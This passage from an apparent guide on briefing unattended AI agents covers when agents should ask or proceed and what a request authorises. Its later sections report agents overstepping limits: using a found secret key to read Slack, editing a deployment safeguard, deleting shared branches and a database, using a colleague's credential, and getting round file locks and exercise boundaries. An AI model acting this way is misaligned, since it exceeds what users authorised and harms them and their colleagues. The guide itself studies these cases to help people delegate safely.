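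Shihipar recommends having the agent look for the gaps while its user is still there. The simplest way is for the user to ask the agent to interview them about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the overall design. Some of the developers in the Reddit discussions use a ready-made instruction called "grill-me", which tells the agent to keep asking until it has no more questions. Pu and colleagues' study seems to support asking one question at a time. When they had a model grade the questions that agents asked the simulated user, the most common fault was combining several questions into one.

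An interview will go better if the agent reads the material first. In the login example, an agent that had read both the code and the tests could have asked which expiry time was right. But an agent can't be expected to ask about a decision that isn't reflected in anything it reads.

A draft plan also reveals the agent's assumptions. Shihipar asks for one that starts with the decisions he is most likely to change, such as how the program will store its data and what its users will see, and ends with the routine work. OpenAI recommends that a plan list each requirement and where it is addressed, what should happen on failure, and any open questions that would materially affect the work. The list makes it easy to spot a requirement the agent has dropped.

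There is a little evidence that planning exposes uncertainty. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on simulated office tasks, and the version with explicit planning asked the most questions. The simplest prompting had the best overall success rate, but planning did help on tasks that the agent could not do without obtaining missing information.

Developers also have agents criticise plans. One developer drafts a plan alone and then asks an agent to stress-test it. Another has Claude write the plan and Codex review it, and the two go back and forth until they agree. Such a review can find contradictions, forgotten steps and weak reasoning. It is much less likely to find that the plan departs from what the user wants, because the second model also lacks context the user hasn't provided, such as what was said at last week's meeting. The two models may agree only because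 they made the same guess about what the user wants.

Prototypes help when people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Shihipar has the agent mock up a new toolbar in a single page with made-up data before it changes the real application. For a dashboard, he asks for four very different designs and reacts to them. Prototypes help less when the person can't judge the options. While making the launch video for Claude Fable, Shihipar asked for several versions of the colour grading (the adjustment of colour and contrast) but couldn't choose, because he didn't know what good grading looked like. He then asked the model to teach him about it.

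That last request is an example of what he calls a blind spot pass. The user says what they already know and asks the agent to explain what they are probably overlooking, so they can write a better prompt. For example, someone adding a new login method to an unfamiliar program might learn that an earlier team tried the same thing and gave up.

Shihipar concludes that when a long task comes back wrong, the user probably needed to spend more time on the unknowns. This conclusion puts a lot of the responsibility on the user, and it comes from the company that sells the model. In Huang and colleagues' test, almost a quarter of runs failed with nothing missing from the instructions, so a bad result doesn't prove that the brief was bad. Planning also takes time, so if the whole job takes five minutes and a mistake is easy to see, running it twice may be faster than an interview.

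Some unknowns will come up only during the work, however well the user prepares. Shihipar has the agent keep a notes file for them. If the agent has to depart from the plan, it should "pick the conservative option", record the departure and carry on.

### Putting the answers in one place

After an interview, the user's requirements are scattered over a long conversation, and some later replies change earlier ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives its instructions this way. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. They ran each conversation ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

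When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. The wording wasn't the reason, because the models reached 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. Their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to give a complete answer too early, based on assumptions about what they hadn't yet been told, and then stick to it when the missing facts arrived.

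Even in a chat, a later message doesn't always fully make up for missing instructions. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instructions piecemeal, 76.6 when a final message repeated them all, and 93.0 when it had the complete instructions from the start.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the effect may well be different today. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training can largely close the gap, in tests on models including the small Llama 3.1 8B. The original study also used a simulated user, who may have been more or less orderly than a real one.

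Anthropic's two guides differ on whether to start the task in a new session. Once he is satisfied with a plan, Shihipar opens a new session and gives it the finished documents. The guide to office work recommends starting the task in the conversation where the user brainstormed, because the model already has the goal, the constraints and the decisions. Neither guide reports a comparison of the two approaches. Laban and colleagues' results favour the new session, since a finished brief resembles the single message that worked nearly as well as the original prompt, whereas the old conversation also contains every idea the user rejected. The user can also read a separate brief through before the run and check the result against it afterwards, and the agent can reread it if compaction has removed the early messages.

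### One request, rewritten as a brief

Suppose the office manager of a small wholesaler wants to post a printed catalogue to customers in January. The addresses are in a workbook called customers.xlsx, which has two sheets from different systems. In a chat, the manager would upload it and type "Clean up this customer list". The model might fix capital letters and spacing. The manager would reply that the duplicates are the real problem, then that the Leeds and York branches of one company aren't duplicates, and so on until the list was right.

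If an agent is to do the job overnight, those replies have to go into the brief:

| Part | Line in the brief | Wrong guess it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Make one mailing list from customers.xlsx, with one row for each address that should get our printed catalogue. | "Clean up" means tidying the formatting |
| Reason and audience | The printer posts the catalogues on 12 January. A spare copy costs us £4, but a customer we miss may not order this spring. | When two rows might be duplicates, merging them is the safe choice |
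| Material | The Orders sheet is current. Nobody has updated the Old CRM sheet since 2024, so use it only for customers who aren't in Orders. | Both sheets are equally reliable, or the longer address is the better one |
| Constraint | Leave out anyone with "no post" in column K. | Column K is an old note that doesn't matter here |
| Constraint | Work on a copy, and use only these two sheets. | It is fine to overwrite the original, or to fill in missing postcodes from the web |
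| Non-goal | Don't merge branches of the same company, and don't correct company names. | Leeds and York are one customer entered twice |
| Test of completion | Every row from both sheets is either in the new list or on an "Omitted" sheet with the reason. The two counts add up to the number of rows we started with. | The job is finished when the list looks tidy |
| Form | Save the list as a CSV file with the columns name, street, town, postcode. Put the Omitted sheet in a separate workbook. | The printer can read a formatted workbook |
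| Anything else | If these lines don't settle a case, keep the row and mention it in your report. | An odd row is an error to delete |

The manager could have written some of these lines unprompted, but probably not all of them. An agent that opened the workbook during an interview would see two sheets with conflicting addresses and could ask which was current, and it might also ask about column K. The branches are an unknown known, something the manager knows but wouldn't think to mention. A trial on the first fifty rows would bring them out, because the manager would notice that York had disappeared. Only the manager knows how serious it would be to miss a customer.

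The line about cost helps the agent decide cases that the other lines don't cover. For example, the list might have "J. Okafor, 14 Mill Lane" and "Okafor Catering, 14 Mill Lane", and the agent can't tell from the other lines whether these are the same customer. Since a spare catalogue costs £4 and a lost customer costs far more, the agent should keep both entries. If the manager wanted to count customers for the bank instead, the answer would change, because keeping both might inflate the figure.

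The test of completion is whether the row counts add up. If the two sheets have 4,200 rows between them and the new list has 3,350, the Omitted sheet must have 850. The manager can check this in a few seconds to catch rows that vanished without explanation. The manager still has to read some of the reasons, because the count won't show whether the agent left out a row for a bad reason.

A manager in a hurry could drop the line about columns, because rearranging them afterwards takes a minute, but the "no post" line has to stay. Without it, the list might show no sign of a mistake, and the catalogue would already have been delivered by the time a customer complained.

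## When the agent should ask, assume or stop

Even a good brief leaves some cases open, and the agent may find them only partway through the work. It can then ask the user, or assume an answer and carry on. Asking doesn't always interrupt the work, because the agent may be able to do something else while it waits. If it can do nothing useful without the answer, asking means stopping. In these cases the agent is unsure what the user wants. Permission for a risky action is a separate matter, because an agent can know exactly what the user wants and still not be allowed to do it.

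### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that worked inside Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of acting is

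p × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

The same formula works for asking and for doing nothing. Here are some invented values:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when p is below about 0.38, act when p is above about 0.78, and ask in between. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher p before acting. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so LookOut should act at a lower p.

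Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the user to pick the day. An agent that can't determine which of two logos is current could leave a labelled space for the logo in the document.

### A rule for unattended work

LookOut could often do nothing without much harm, because the user was at the keyboard and could make the appointment by hand. An agent that does nothing leaves its task undone, so it has to choose between asking and acting on its best reading of the request. Let q be the chance that this reading is wrong, L the loss if it is, and D the loss from waiting for an answer, including the bother to the user. The average loss is q × L from acting and D from asking, so the agent should ask when q × L is greater than D.

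Suppose an agent is writing a sales report and thinks there is a 20% chance that "last quarter" means the financial quarter rather than the calendar one. Redoing the report would take 60 minutes, so the expected loss from guessing is 12 minutes. Now suppose another agent is equally unsure about the wording of a questionnaire it is about to send to thousands of patients. If it guesses wrong, staff would need 500 hours to repeat the survey, so the expected loss is 100 hours.

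| Task | Expected loss from guessing | If an answer takes one minute | If an answer takes eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | 12 minutes | Ask | Proceed and record the assumption |
| Questionnaire | 100 hours | Stop and ask | Stop and ask |

The table weighs an hour of waiting the same as an hour of rework, which is often wrong. If nobody needs the sales report until Friday, a night's delay does almost no harm, and the agent may as well ask. The rule also depends on the answer settling the question.

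Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, dropped that last assumption. Their agent imagines the possible answers to a question, estimates how likely each one is, and works out the best action after each. The value of the question is

(expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now)

The agent should ask a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the trouble of asking. A question has no value if every likely answer leads to the same action. For example, an agent may not know whether a summary is for the chair or the whole board, but it doesn't need to ask if both want the same two pages.

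Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best of the hand-tuned alternatives, which included asking whenever confidence fell below a fixed level. A fixed level ignores the stakes, so the agent needs no more confidence to make a diagnosis than to guess an animal in a game. But the tasks were short, and in most of them the agent chose from a known list of possibilities. In a longer task, the user may want something that isn't on the agent's list.

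### Making a question cheaper

An agent can reduce D by first doing everything that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose a job takes eight hours, the user is away for the night, and the question affects only the last hour of work. If the agent asks at the start and stops, the user answers in the morning and waits eight hours. If it does the other seven hours of work before stopping, the user waits only one hour after answering. With q at 0.2 and L at ten hours, the expected loss from guessing is two hours, so the agent should guess if asking would delay the job by eight hours, but ask if the delay would be one hour.

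Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend that an agent do the work it can before asking a question. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* supplies an instruction to do all the work that doesn't depend on the answer, then state the assumption made and continue. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, the model should instead deliver what it has finished and end with the question. OpenAI tells GPT-6 Astra to prepare "a concrete, reviewable result" before it asks for anything.

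The agent can also reduce q and L. Reading the project's files may settle the doubt and bring q close to zero. Recording an assumption where the user will see it reduces L, because the user can correct it before building on it. In the catalogue example, the agent keeps both Okafor entries and mentions them in its report, so the manager can delete one in seconds.

Postponing a question is a bad idea when most of the work depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the cost of delay by removing information from tasks and supplying it at set points during the run. The agents couldn't ask, so the experiment measured only what the information was worth at each point. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

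| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start and hardly at all by the end. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that began with the wrong tools soon used up much of the run. In code repair, even late information helped, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its earlier code. Gulati and colleagues' own code-repair results therefore contradict their conclusion that information arriving after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than no information at all. Each row covers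 fewer than 30 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

The results still support asking about the goal first, which in an unattended run means asking before the user leaves. In a separate test on office tasks, models that decided for themselves when to ask did so much later or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

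### What the companies advise

OpenAI and Anthropic both supply text to stop their models from pausing too often. OpenAI wrote its text because GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to ask questions. OpenAI uses it to instruct the model to "bias towards action", to treat phrases such as "can you..." as instructions to do the work, and to continue without asking unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also notes that, by default, the model tends to ask questions that don't block its work. These take some of the user's attention but don't delay the result, so in an unattended run they are much less disruptive than a question that ends the loop.

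Anthropic describes a slightly different problem, in which Claude Fable 5.1, like Claude Fable 5, sometimes announces the next step instead of taking it, or asks "Shall I apply this?" about something the user has already requested. Anthropic supplies two passages to prevent this and says the first alone keeps most of the effect. Much of that effect comes from its opening sentence, a reminder that the user isn't watching.

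In the rule's terms, that sentence means that D is large. It should therefore stop the model from asking "Shall I apply this?" when the answer is hardly in doubt, while leaving the questions for which q × L is large. But Anthropic warns that the passage can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to check this on their own tasks. The second passage may help, since it instructs the model to check in when different readings "would lead to materially different work". Anthropic gives no figures for either effect.

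An experiment by Pu and colleagues gives some idea of how large the unwanted effect might be. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 100 incomplete tasks under four descriptions of the user, with three attempts at each task. A simulated user always answered its questions, so only the description changed. The gain is how much more of each task the model completed, on average, when it could ask questions than when it couldn't.

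| What the model was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with it and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Telling the model that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions than saying nothing, but raised the score by only 2.3 points. Telling it that the user was very busy led to 62 fewer questions and lowered the score by 6.6 points. The extra questions helped little, but the lost ones had been almost as useful as the average question. The test used one older model, and some of the differences may be due to chance, but the result fits Anthropic's warning. A general instruction to leave the user alone can suppress useful questions along with pointless ones.

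A user could instead tell the agent the consequences of waiting and of mistakes, which it often can't work out for itself. For example, the user could write, "I can answer until six, then not until eight tomorrow. If a wrong guess would take me less than an hour to fix, choose the most likely reading and list it under Assumptions. If it would take more than a day, finish everything else and leave me the question." None of these experiments tested wording like this, but it sets a threshold for asking that suits the job.

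### What agents do when they can ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of how much a coding agent benefits from having its questions answered. A model wrote vaguer versions of 500 real reports of software problems. Agents received the full report, the vague version alone, or the vague version with access to a simulated user who had read the full report. Being able to question this user raised the number of problems solved by up to 74%. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, and the weakest model reached 54% of its own.

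The instructions in that part of the study required the agents to ask. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the choice to the agents and mixed full reports with vague ones, most agents couldn't tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. When told that asking was critical to success, it missed 18% and asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full ones. Stronger encouragement didn't work for every model. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

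The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking, and needed about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, used about six to get roughly the same amount of information, because it asked about some things it could have looked up.

These models are now old, and starting with a vague report is only one way for a gap to arise. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested gaps that mostly come to light during the work. They built 300 tasks in programming and database queries, each with three to five gaps. One query, for instance, asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database defines "quick". A simulated colleague would answer any question that was about one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, again counting a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

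| Model | Success with all information supplied | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common engineering practice that they always have a plausible default.

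The drop in success makes the models' judgement look worse than it was, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent that notices each gap 61% of the time will notice all four in a task only about 14% of the time. In everyday work, missing one of four details may spoil only part of the result.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, and the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This is a strong reason to let the agent work with the material before it asks the user questions.

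The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without showing any doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Telling an agent to stop when it is stuck might help with the second failure, but it would do little for an agent that hasn't detected that anything is missing.

Training may help with both. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and some of the improvement carried over between database work and programming. Models can therefore differ in how readily they ask, so a prompt written to stop one model from asking too much may make its successor ask too little.

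How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness. In the test by Huang and colleagues, which used models from 2026, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions. The same models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of such runs in the other three harnesses.

### When the agent doesn't notice the doubt

The rule depends on the agent's own estimate of q, and calculating correctly won't make up for a wrong estimate. If the agent preparing the patient questionnaire never realises that the wording could mean two things, it will put q at zero, calculate an expected loss of zero, and send the questionnaire.

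Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often with unstated restrictions. They estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if somebody had answered every question they asked, by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. When the goal was missing, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because having somebody available to answer is little help to an agent that doesn't know it is about to break a rule.

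The problem also occurs outside software. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that search the literature and write long reports with citations. The researchers removed details from research questions, such as the period or population of interest, or replaced technical terms with vaguer ones. All three agents most often answered without any sign that they had noticed something was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking.

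The resulting reports covered less of what the original question asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked only the references could miss the problem. One of the researchers' original questions was which countries adopted home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without the mention of the pandemic, an agent could write an accurate, well-sourced report about the wrong years.

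Reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that didn't in three of four comparisons, but this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which is when a guess is most likely to be wrong. The scores also didn't measure how easy the mistake was to find. A reader who sees "I assumed you meant 2020 to 2022" can correct it in one message.

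Rearranged, the rule is that the agent should ask when q is greater than D ÷ L. For the sales report with an eight-hour wait, D is greater than L, so the agent should go ahead however unsure it is. For the questionnaire with the same wait, D ÷ L is 8 ÷ 500, or 1.6%. The agent would have to be more than 98.4% sure of its reading to go ahead, and nothing in these experiments suggests that agents can judge their own certainty that precisely. When a mistake would do dozens of times more harm than a delay, the user should name the stopping point in the brief: "Show me the questionnaire before you send it, even if you are sure it is right." Anthropic advises developers who need particular confirmations to add a sentence listing them after the opening sentence of its text for Claude Fable 5.1.

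For less serious mistakes, the user can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent feeling unsure. Wen and colleagues found that when a question lacked details, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read. They suggest using this as a warning sign. Similarly, a user could have the agent list the main choices behind its result and say whether each came from the brief, a particular file or its own judgement. In the login example, the agent would have to write that the thirty-minute expiry came from the tests. The programmer, who knows that the tests are out of date, could then spot the mistake.

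## What a request authorises

An agent can be right about what its user wants and still lack permission for the way it gets there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, describes a user who asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked in a running service's settings, found a secret key, and used it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. The request covered debugging, but nothing in the conversation gave permission to take the key. (This happened in a simulation, in which OpenAI replayed real tasks from its employees and a model invented the tools' responses.)

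The agent wouldn't have prevented this by weighing the drawbacks of asking a question against the harm of a wrong guess, because it had guessed the user's goal correctly.

### Scope, authorisation and reversibility

The scope of a request is the work it covers. Authorisation is the user's permission for a particular action, either stated outright or clearly implied by the request. An action is reversible if somebody can easily undo its effects. Routine actions are usually in scope, authorised and reversible. For example, if a user asks an agent to correct a formula, the correction is part of the requested work, the user has permitted it, and it is easy to undo.

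An action can be in scope without being authorised or reversible. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the new price list to every customer. Sending the emails is in scope and explicitly authorised, but it can't be undone. If an agent asked to correct one formula also renames a dozen confusing columns, the user can restore the old names in a minute, but the renaming is out of scope and leaves them with twelve unexpected changes to review. In the notification case, the debugging was in scope, but the agent wasn't authorised to take the key. Scope applies to the work and authorisation to each action, so an agent can stay within its task and still do something nobody allowed.

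Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition of overreach. If A is the set of actions that the request authorises, outright or by implication, an action is overeager when

action ∉ A, and the action either changes something or reads something sensitive

Under this definition, deleting the wrong file is overreach even if the user can restore it, although the harm is smaller. Some actions that change nothing also count, such as reading saved passwords. After an agent reads a password, nobody can be certain that it has been erased from the agent's logs and its provider's systems, so the usual remedy is to change the password.

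Whether an action is reversible depends on its surroundings. Deleting a database is reversible if a good backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased it too.

### Three requests and what they left open

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went too far, and has published several examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones, and could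 have made that clear by writing, "Delete the branches on my machine that we have already merged, and leave the shared server alone." A user who did want the server tidied could first ask the agent to list the branches it would delete.

Another user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user had authorised it to cancel only their own job, but the agent had guessed which one that was, and its pick could have belonged to somebody else. The brief needed to identify the job and cover the case where the agent couldn't find it: "Cancel job 48213, which I started this morning. If no job with that number is running under my name, cancel nothing and tell me."

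In a third example, the system refused an agent's login partway through a task. The agent began searching configuration files for other credentials, which could have been issued for a different purpose. A suitable instruction would be: "Use only the login I have set up for this task. If the system refuses it, do whatever you can without it and report the error." The second sentence matters because an agent that knows only the task may treat a refused login as another problem to solve.

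Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how often agents use a credential they find. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a model play the user and the tools from there. In one scenario, the system refused the user's own credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. The true tendency may be stronger, because in some sessions the agent never found the credential.

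In one of these sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the user's work from a colleague's account. The simulated user objected to this and asked whether the agent could close the submission. The agent logged in as the colleague again to close it. The user wanted the submission closed but had just ruled out the only way the agent could close it, so the agent should have left that step to the user.

Questions cause a milder version of the same problem. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, and the models changed files in 6% to 31% of sessions. When asked two questions about a design choice, Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. Some edits across the sessions were trivial. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automatic scoring on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documents. A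 user who wants only an answer can write "Explain this, but don't change anything."

### Narrow and broad readings

A request such as "can we fix this?" can reasonably be read as a question or as an instruction. Under Anthropic's rules for approving actions in Claude Code, it is a question and does not authorise the agent to fix anything. OpenAI's suggested prompts treat the similar phrase "can you..." as an instruction.

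Anthropic's approval rules interpret requests narrowly, treating whatever the agent chooses on its own as "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". Even "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. This protects the user from an agent's guesses about consent, but a user who did want the whole batch deleted will find the branches still there in the morning. No brief can list every permission a long job will need, so an agent that followed this interpretation strictly would often stop over something its user would have allowed. Anthropic makes some exceptions, such as allowing edits inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review them through version control.

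OpenAI supplies prompt text that lets the model treat a request as broad authorisation. The model doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, read-only actions, or anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". It still needs the user's approval for some steps, such as publishing a site or writing to an external application.

The broad reading depends on the agent correctly judging what is reversible and what the user implied. Anthropic lists mistakes about reversibility among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test one, or somebody else's branch for its own. Agents can also misjudge what the user implied. OpenAI's system card attributes overreach in coding partly to models assuming that they may do anything the user hasn't "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The suggested prompts don't permit that much,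 but an agent strongly inclined to finish its task could easily start acting as if they did.

A case in the system card shows how hard it can be to tell what a request implies. In an emergency, a user told GPT-6 Astra to change some code and release it straight from a branch that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model edited the safeguard to make an exception. OpenAI classed this as an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to, so permission to reach a result evidently doesn't extend to removing whatever prevents it. Arguably, the user had plainly asked for this result and the exception was the only way to get it. But the user may not have known about the safeguard, and it may have existed to protect the whole team from requests like this one.

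Anthropic takes a middle position in its suggested prompt for unattended runs, which tells the agent to proceed with "reversible actions that follow from the original request". An action must therefore meet both conditions, whereas either is enough under OpenAI's sentence taken on its own. Renaming columns unasked is reversible but doesn't follow from the request. OpenAI's sentence would permit it, while under Anthropic's prompt the agent would suggest it at the end of the run. Anthropic reports that a similar instruction for coding greatly reduced unrequested additions without measurably changing the model's success rate. If so, interpreting scope narrowly has little downside, at least in programming.

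Neither company's text makes clear whether an agent should send emails that the task calls for but that can't be unsent. The user should specify this in the brief by writing either "send them" or "leave them as drafts".

Qu and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how the two approaches compare in practice. They ran agents on 500 harmless tasks that offered opportunities to overreach, such as tidying a folder where an old file held the only copy of some passwords. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which was set up permissively, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks on average across models, but that figure may leave out tasks that went unfinished because the agent was waiting for an answer, since the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

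Users can apply one reading in one place and the other elsewhere. The instruction "Inside this folder, do whatever the task needs. Outside it, do only what I have listed" gives the agent freedom where mistakes do little harm. This works only if everything in the folder can be recovered.

Users can also grant permission for many steps at once by approving a plan before the run, which makes a narrow reading more practical. However, they may approve more than they realise. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, and five said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable for code, but not for a plan that includes a payment. A user short of time could ask the agent to list every irreversible step at the top of the plan, then read at least that list.

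### Written and enforced limits

A written limit, such as "don't spend more than £50", works only if the model follows it. With an enforced limit, something outside the model blocks the action, whatever the model decides. The user might give the agent a prepaid card with £50 on it, an account that can read the customer records but not change them, or a separate copy of the data. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, describes controls that let administrators restrict the model to approved websites and applications.

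Several tests have compared the same models with and without a written limit:

| Test | Model | What the added text covered | Overreach without it | Overreach with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 76 tasks in Claude Code | GLM-4.6 | What the user had consented to | 17.1% | 0% |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 15.8% | 3.9% |
| Lim and Neo, a locked file | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra | A ban on changing locked files | 87–94% | 0% |
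| The same | Kimi K3 | The same | 87–94% | 13% |
| OpenAI, unauthorised transactions in office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | When to get the user's approval | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | The same | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The researchers designed all these tasks to tempt the agent, so the percentages don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The benefit of a written limit also fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 for GLM-4.6 when Qu and colleagues varied other features of the tasks at the same time. Still, a one-sentence limit takes almost no effort to write, and in these tests it usually prevented most of the overreach.

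Explicit instructions don't always keep an agent within its limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated security exercises that were very hard to solve by permitted means. The model went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The second rate is 0.4%, and an agent with that chance of breaking a rule each night would probably break it within a year. That may be acceptable for a rule about file names, but a rule about the company's bank account needs an enforced limit as well.

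In the same exercises, the model often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An unattended agent may well receive such messages, such as an out-of-office reply. The user can rule them out as consent by writing in the brief, "Only a message from me changes these limits." Some harnesses have a model approve actions in the user's place, but Anthropic reports that its approval model sometimes mistakes a loosely related request for consent.

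Enforced limits also have weaknesses. They are usually too coarse to match what the user wants. An account that lets an agent correct a customer's address also lets it replace the address with a wrong one. An agent that meets an unexplained barrier may also mistake it for a fault. In Lim and Neo's test, all three models got round the lock on a file in at least 87% of sessions when their instructions didn't mention locked files. Some described this as a repair. However, the agents had the power to remove the lock, so it was hardly an enforced limit. In a similar test, OpenAI had models run into warnings and access refusals during office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

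The two kinds of limit work best together. The enforced limit holds when the agent ignores the brief or the user forgot to include something. The written limit tells the agent that the barrier is deliberate, so it doesn't waste time looking for a way around it, and covers distinctions that access rights can't make. A missing limit of either kind matters less when a user is present, because they may see that the agent is about to use the wrong file and stop it.

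Better models may reduce the need for both. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model produced unintended outcomes at a rate of 2.4% in the company's computer-use safety test, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers mistakes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour and ran the models in a simple harness without the protections its products normally add. The improvement is probably real, since a related set of tests in the system card shows a drop from 18.8% to 3.4%. But the measured size of the problem depends heavily on who designs the test. In OpenAI's exercise with difficult or impossible security tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while the UK institute found 60 cases in its own exercise.

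### When the brief is wrong about the surroundings

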